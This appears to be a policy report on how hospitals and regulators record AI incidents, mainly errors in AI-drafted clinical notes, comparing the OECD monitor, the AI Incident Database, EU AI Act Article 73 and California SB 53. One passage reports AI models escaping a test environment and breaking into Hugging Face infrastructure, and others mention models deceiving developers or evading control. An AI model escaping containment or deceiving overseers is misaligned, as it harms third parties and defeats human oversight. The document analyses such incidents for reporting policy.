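Hospitals still need a way to turn incident records into decisions. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by an AI system report their experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. Each set of reports concerns one system. General AI incident databases collect news stories about many systems, which makes it hard to learn how any one of them behaves.

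Dai and colleagues illustrate the benefit with VAERS, the US system for reporting problems after vaccination. Early in the COVID-19 vaccine campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of the VAERS reports suggested that the problem was limited to younger men. Combined reports about an AI scribe might similarly show that its errors are concentrated in visits with an interpreter, a pattern that no single clinic would have enough cases to notice.

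Dai and colleagues contrast this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond, but they know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in the complaints. A scribe vendor that corrects each reported note and closes the ticket would make the same mistake.

A hospital could decide in advance when repeated reports of an error require action. For example, if three clinicians in one month each reported a note that listed a stopped drug as continued, reviewers would check 299 notes from visits with medication changes. If they confirmed the error, the hospital would warn its clinicians, notify the vendor, and consider switching off the affected template. The threshold of three is arbitrary, but a written rule makes it harder to dismiss every report as a one-off.

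Who administers the incident records affects what can be done with them. The vendor knows when it changed the software and can fix the software, but it can also withhold bad results. A hospital can change how its clinicians use the scribe, but it sees only its own notes. An outside body can compare hospitals and apply public pressure, though it may lack technical details and stable funding. No single administrator has both the information and the independence, so hospitals should send their records to more than one.

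A hospital can monitor the effects of AI itself. UCSF has a platform for this called IMPACC (Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care), which Yazdany describes as a way to follow those effects over time. Its framework covers use, workflow, patients' and professionals' experiences, automation bias, and deskilling (the loss of skills that people no longer practice). The team is also building language models to tag critical safety events in clinicians' comments. Such monitoring could detect gradual changes that nobody would file as an incident. Yazdany reports that the average progress note grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, or about 5%. Longer notes aren't necessarily worse, but they give clinicians more to check.

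Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on it. At the same workshop, Lee described hospitals' monitoring after deployment as "dashboards no one has staff to act on".

### Who should receive the record

The vendor should receive the record first, because it can search for the same fault across its customers. The hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing whether it reproduced the error, which versions are affected, and when a correction will be ready. The hospital should also ask the vendor to warn every customer that uses an affected version, since a hospital usually doesn't know who those customers are.

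Vendors may have little financial reason to send such warnings. Raj Ratwani said at the event covered by Healthcare Innovation that electronic health record vendors typically have contracts that protect them from liability, and that he sees something similar happening with AI. Hospitals should therefore write the duty to warn into the contract. The Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend agreeing on how vendors will tell hospitals about model changes, so that staff know when to retest the software.

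Hospitals need another way to report an incident in case the vendor doesn't respond. ECRI investigates reports sent to its free, confidential network, shares its findings with the person who filed the report, and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about a hazard. The hospital should also send its analysis to its patient safety organization and, if the software is a medical device, consider filing a device report.

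### Objections to keeping such records

Hospitals' first objection will be the workload. If a full record takes 30 minutes, a hospital that completes 20 a month will spend ten hours on them, plus time for sampling. Much of the record can be filled in automatically, because the software already stores the document type, version, edit history and number of notes. A small clinic can't be expected to complete the rest, but it can flag the error and let the vendor or an outside reviewer do it.

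Lawsuits are a more serious concern. A document that quotes the false line and names the people who missed it would be useful to a patient's lawyer. Because legal privilege can protect the hospital's analysis but not the original draft or transcript, the hospital could keep the record in two parts. The part for the vendor would list the product, the inputs, the quoted passage and the number of documents. The hospital would prepare the other part, containing its judgments about reliance, missed checks and causation, within its patient safety organization's process. This won't remove the risk, and lawyers should approve it before an incident. A patient has a fair claim to know that a false record contributed to her injury, so the hospital shouldn't use the split to hide the facts from her.

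A reader at another hospital needs a version number and the wrong sentence, not the model's code or its hidden instructions, so a record can be useful without exposing the trade secrets vendors may worry about. But contracts can prevent hospitals from sharing even that much. Fox and colleagues paraphrased most of the notes they discussed because the products' terms didn't allow them to reproduce the text at length, and they referred to the products only by letter. Their findings are useful to researchers, but a hospital can't tell from them whether it uses the scribe that dropped the diagnoses. Buyers should insist on the right to name the product and quote a faulty passage in a safety report.

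The details that help others learn from an incident can also identify the patient. Removing the patient's name may not be enough if the record describes a rare disease, an unusual drug and the date of a visit to a small clinic. The tacrolimus record could give the quarter instead of the date, omit the diagnosis and quote only the sentence about stopping the drug, and another hospital could still search for the error. For other faults, the identifying detail is the one others need, such as a rare language that the scribe transcribes badly. The hospital should then share the full details only with the vendor, where the law and the contract allow it, and publish a more general description.

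## Applying these lessons to AI incident reporting in general

A law firm that files an AI-drafted motion and a company that ships AI-written code have much the same problem as a hospital that uses an AI-drafted clinical document. In each case, somebody approved text that a model wrote, and the same fault may be in other people's work. Several schemes collect AI incidents from every field, but most would miss a patient injury caused by an AI draft.

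### The main schemes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor built from news stories. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies the stories, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day. An event is an "incident" if AI led to harm and a "hazard" if AI could plausibly lead to harm.

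The OECD has also written a common reporting framework, which its *AI Incidents* presents as a way to make records from different countries comparable. People can't yet submit reports under the framework because the OECD is still developing the process.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of published accounts that people submit. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors apply a version of the but-for test without ruling on whether each allegation is true.

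*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The usual limit is 15 days, or 10 after a death. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adds that an organization using the system, such as a hospital, should tell the supplier within 24 hours.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They also include injuries that follow the theft of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier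 AI laws that deal with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### One wrong discharge summary

Suppose a man with arthritis goes home from hospital with an AI-drafted discharge summary that lists his methotrexate as daily when it should be weekly. The hospital doctor signs the summary, the family doctor copies the dose into a prescription, and the drug damages the man's bone marrow. He spends two weeks back in hospital and recovers. A small vendor supplied the drafting software, which runs on a large AI company's frontier model.

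| Scheme | What triggers a record | What happens in this case |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | News coverage of harm, or of a plausible risk of harm, from AI | No entry unless a news outlet covers it. With coverage, it would probably count as an incident |
| OECD common reporting framework | A submission, once the OECD opens the process | Nobody can submit it yet |
| AI Incident Database | A published account of harm or near harm that probably needed the AI to happen | Eligible, but only if somebody publishes an account and submits it |
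| Article 73 | Serious harm from a high-risk AI system | Probably no report, because software that only drafts documents is unlikely to be high-risk |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | No report, because the injury fits none of the law's categories |

The man's injury is serious enough for Article 73 because the Commission's draft counts a hospital admission as serious harm. The draft also treats harm that results from misleading a physician as indirectly caused by the AI. The obstacle to reporting the injury is the type of product. If the software were a medical device that needed outside certification, it could be high-risk, but Article 73 would then limit reports to breaches of fundamental rights and leave injuries to the device rules. The company behind the underlying model may have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but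 it would probably never hear about the man's injury.

SB 53 would not apply even if the same fault killed 60 patients in 60 hospitals. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also requires the harm to come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with making weapons, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model evading control, and a wrong dose is none of these. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the law excludes harm from a model combined with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute. That exclusion would not apply here because the model wrote the dose.

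Other hospitals would learn little from a report under SB 53. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets members of the public report incidents but exempts reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will produce an annual summary of anonymized, combined information.

The AI Incident Database comes closest to covering the case, and its treatment of near misses depends on who caught the error. If a pharmacist had noticed the daily dose and refused to dispense it, the event could count as near harm, because somebody outside the system prevented the injury. If the hospital doctor had corrected the draft before signing it, the event would probably not qualify, because the guide generally excludes errors that never leave private drafts. This limit is sensible for a public archive, but it means that only hospitals and vendors can collect the corrected drafts, which are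 the most plentiful evidence of what the software gets wrong.

### When Article 73 starts

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that July has made the date uncertain. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers part of Chapter III of the AI Act, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

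Sources disagree on when the incident-reporting duty starts. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, applies the 2027 and 2028 dates to incident reporting as well. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives August 2, 2026, as the start date for AI in regulated products.

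The bank's reading is probably closer to how the law will work, because the rules that define a high-risk system have also been postponed. A duty on suppliers of high-risk systems is hard to enforce before any system is legally high-risk. But the wording better supports the earlier date, so a cautious supplier would prepare to report now.

Many older products will remain outside the Act for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment also gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems built on the supplier's own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A vendor that built its own model would therefore deal with a different authority from one that licensed a model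 from another company.

### A news story and a set of user reports

In May 2026, the OECD monitor added an entry titled *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals*. It describes reports from clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, California, that the AI scribe Abridge often produced inaccurate notes, which they had to correct. It also covers proposals to relax federal safeguards.

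The monitor labels this an incident and gives the harm type as physical injury, but the entry describes no injured patient. Its AI-written explanation counts clinicians' corrections and "potential for patient harm" as harm that has already occurred. The extra work burdens clinicians, but it isn't an injury to a patient. Under the OECD's definitions, an error that could hurt a patient but hasn't is a hazard. Anyone using the monitor to count injuries from AI scribes would count one here without evidence that it happened.

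The comments that UCSF physicians left on AI drafts make a useful comparison.

| | OECD entry on Kaiser Permanente | Comments by UCSF physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Source | News coverage | Users of the software |
| Number of reports | Not stated | 467 comments |
| Number of drafts | Not stated | 50,123 |
| Link to the wrong text | None | Each comment concerns a particular draft |
| What it misses | Anything journalists don't cover | Errors that physicians don't notice or don't mention |

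News reports can be published without the hospital's or the vendor's consent, which is a clear advantage, but they cover what interests journalists. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some get more attention over time, some get less, and others get it intermittently. News outlets would rarely report that an AI-drafted note left out a patient's remark about chest pain.

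Late news coverage also distorts the count. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. The monitor could therefore count a malpractice verdict five years after an injury as a new incident. Editors of the AI Incident Database avoid this by attaching a later lawsuit to the original record.

### Reporting before anyone has proved the cause

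Hospital staff can seldom tell at first whether an AI draft caused an injury, so they shouldn't have to prove it before they report. Article 73 accepts a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. The Commission's draft guidance seems to interpret this as more likely than not, which is too strict for omissions. In the earlier chest pain example, a correct note would have had a 37.5% chance of preventing the injury. In 100 such cases, correct notes would have prevented about 38 injuries, yet a more-likely-than-not rule would exclude all 100 cases. A rule like the FDA's, which covers devices that *may* have contributed to an injury, would include them.

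Engineers should also be able to report a software failure before they have found the faulty code or know whether AI wrote it. If a pharmacy's ordering system fails after an update, they may need weeks to find the faulty line, and longer to establish whether AI wrote it. But if AI writes most of a company's code, a box marked "AI involved" would be ticked for nearly every failure and would do little to distinguish one failure from another. A better form would record the change that preceded the failure and the tests that missed it.

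This lesson matters less for legal filings, because anyone with access to a legal database can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. Someone has often proven the error before the incident is reported. With an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as sending payments, a log can show what the agent did, but it is harder to know whether the person who approved the payment would have made the same mistake without it.

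Some harms have no identifiable victim. Suppose AI-written code exposes a million customers' addresses, and a few of those customers later suffer fraud. Investigators may never learn whether the criminals used that leak or another one. No record like a patient's chart connects the fault to the injury, so the report should state how many people were exposed without waiting for a confirmed victim.

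### Recording harm whatever the product is called

Article 73 and SB 53 have the same weakness as device reporting, because each depends on a legal category that excludes much of the software people use.

In legal work, for example, the EU's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not AI that helps a lawyer write a motion. The same invented case could therefore come from a high-risk system or an unregulated one, depending on whether the judge got it from the court's own software or from a lawyer who used AI.

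A law written for the most powerful AI models may not cover every serious incident they cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not apply. This is probably because the intrusion caused neither bodily injury nor a catastrophe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may not be.

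According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Dropping the categories altogether would leave it unclear who should receive the reports. A hospital can record any injury to its patients and classify the software later. Courts do something similar when a judge describes a false citation in a public order. A freelance programmer whose AI-written code fails has no equivalent place to report it. The company that runs the affected service may be the most practical choice for collecting reports about code, whatever tool its programmers used.

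### Recording the version

A version number lets others check whether they are using the same faulty software. SB 53 requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it doesn't require a version number. The AI Incident Database has a field for the product or model but no separate field for its version.

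The EU's approach is better at preserving evidence. Under Article 73, a supplier investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. A hospital that wants a scribe vendor to preserve a faulty version usually can't rely on such a rule, so it needs an equivalent contract term.

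Programmers already keep better records than clinicians do. Version control, the software that stores successive copies of a program, can show who changed each line and when. It may not show which model wrote the line or what instructions the model received, so companies would need to add those details. A court filing has a fixed text and date, but a lawyer who used an online chatbot may not know which version of it produced the text.

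The record of an incident involving an AI agent should include the agent's instructions, the tools it could use and the permissions it had, as well as the model's version. The same model may be harmless if it can only read a customer's account and dangerous if it can also change the password. Version numbers are least useful for models that anyone can download and modify, because two companies may run different software under the same name.

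### Counting the uses

Nobody can tell whether a product is getting safer without knowing how much it is used. The AI Incident Database gives the example of aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A count of deaths alone would have hidden part of that improvement, because people now fly much more.

Suppose an AI product causes 40 known incidents in 10 million uses one year and 80 in 40 million the next. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 4 to 2 per million uses. A database built from news reports would show only the doubling, which might itself reflect more press coverage.

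A signed note is a natural unit for counting failures in a hospital, but other fields lack an obvious one. Suppose an AI agent performs 1,000 tasks of 50 actions each, and 10 tasks end in harm, each because of one bad action. The failure rate is 1% of tasks but 0.02% of actions, and the vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. A scribe's error rate similarly depends on whether the reviewer counts notes or sentences. Tasks are usually the better unit, because customers care whether the whole task went wrong.

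Courts know how many documents lawyers file, but not how many of them AI helped to write. Use is even harder to measure for code, since one line may run once a year or a million times a day. AI developers may also regard usage figures as trade secrets, but they could report broad ranges, such as 1 to 10 million uses a month. Ranges that wide could hide a tenfold difference in risk but would still reveal a hundredfold difference.

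### Looking past the person who approved the output

The Commission's draft guidance could encourage investigators to stop once they find that a doctor signed the document. It excludes incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users", and a vendor might argue that a doctor's failure to correct a draft is such an error. The argument is weak because most physicians in the Baltimore–Washington simulation made the same mistake.

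The AI Incident Database handles this better, with separate fields for the developer and for the organization or person who used the system. In their guide for editors, Atherton and McGregor also warn that calling a system "implicated" doesn't make it solely responsible. Even so, one of their sample titles names the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and a bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors, but not the software that produced them.

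Lawyers can reasonably be held to a stricter standard than clinicians because they can check every citation before filing, without having to remember a conversation. Missing an invented case is therefore harder to excuse than missing an omitted symptom. The two situations are more alike when the AI leaves out a real case that hurts the client's argument, because nothing on the page looks wrong and the lawyer can find the gap only by repeating the research.

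When AI-written code contributes to an incident, the investigation should cover the tests, the deadline and the size of the change as well as the reviewer. If a reviewer approves 2,000 new lines in ten minutes because a manager expected it, both have made a poor decision.

Human approval of an agent's actions may be weaker evidence than a doctor's signature. If an agent requests permission 200 times a day, people may start approving by habit. They may also see only the agent's description of the action, such as "clean up old files", when the command would delete the only backup. The record should preserve what the approver saw as well as what the agent did. If the agent acted without approval, the log has to show who authorized it to do so.

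This lesson applies less well to deliberate misuse. When a criminal uses AI to imitate someone's voice and steal money, the criminal is the main cause, and the software may have worked as intended. The developer's safeguards still deserve attention, but a report that treated the criminal as one contributing factor among many would misdescribe the event.

### Aviation's confidential reporting system

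In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the program in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares reports, and the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation another way, it generally waives the penalty for anyone who reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

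The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. That shows many aviation workers will report under these terms, but it doesn't show how many would have reported without them. Denmark provides a more direct comparison. In 2001, it made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change.

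The increase in Danish aviation reports is strong evidence that legal changes can raise reporting. But Denmark also made it an offense not to report, so we can't attribute the whole increase to protection from punishment. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer.

Healthcare has tried a similar separation with less success. Patient safety organizations offer legal privilege, yet voluntary reports still capture only a small share of safety problems. One likely reason is that a doctor who signs a note that omits the patient's chest pain may never find out, whereas a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude often learns of it from the instruments or a controller. Protection from blame makes people more willing to report errors but doesn't help them notice errors, so AI incident reporting schemes also need routine checks of outputs that nobody has complained about.

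Learning from incidents can be kept separate from liability without hiding evidence from injured people. In US aviation, a passenger's lawyer can't use the official accident investigators' conclusion about the cause as evidence in a claim for damages, but can use other evidence. AI incident reporting schemes could similarly protect a person's confidential report while leaving the draft, the log and the version history available to the courts.

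Reporting an error confidentially doesn't replace correcting it. A lawyer who discovers an invented case in a filing has to tell the court, because the judge may be about to rely on it. Likewise, the hospital doctor who discovers the mistaken daily methotrexate dose has to correct the summary and call the patient, whatever protection a report would give her.
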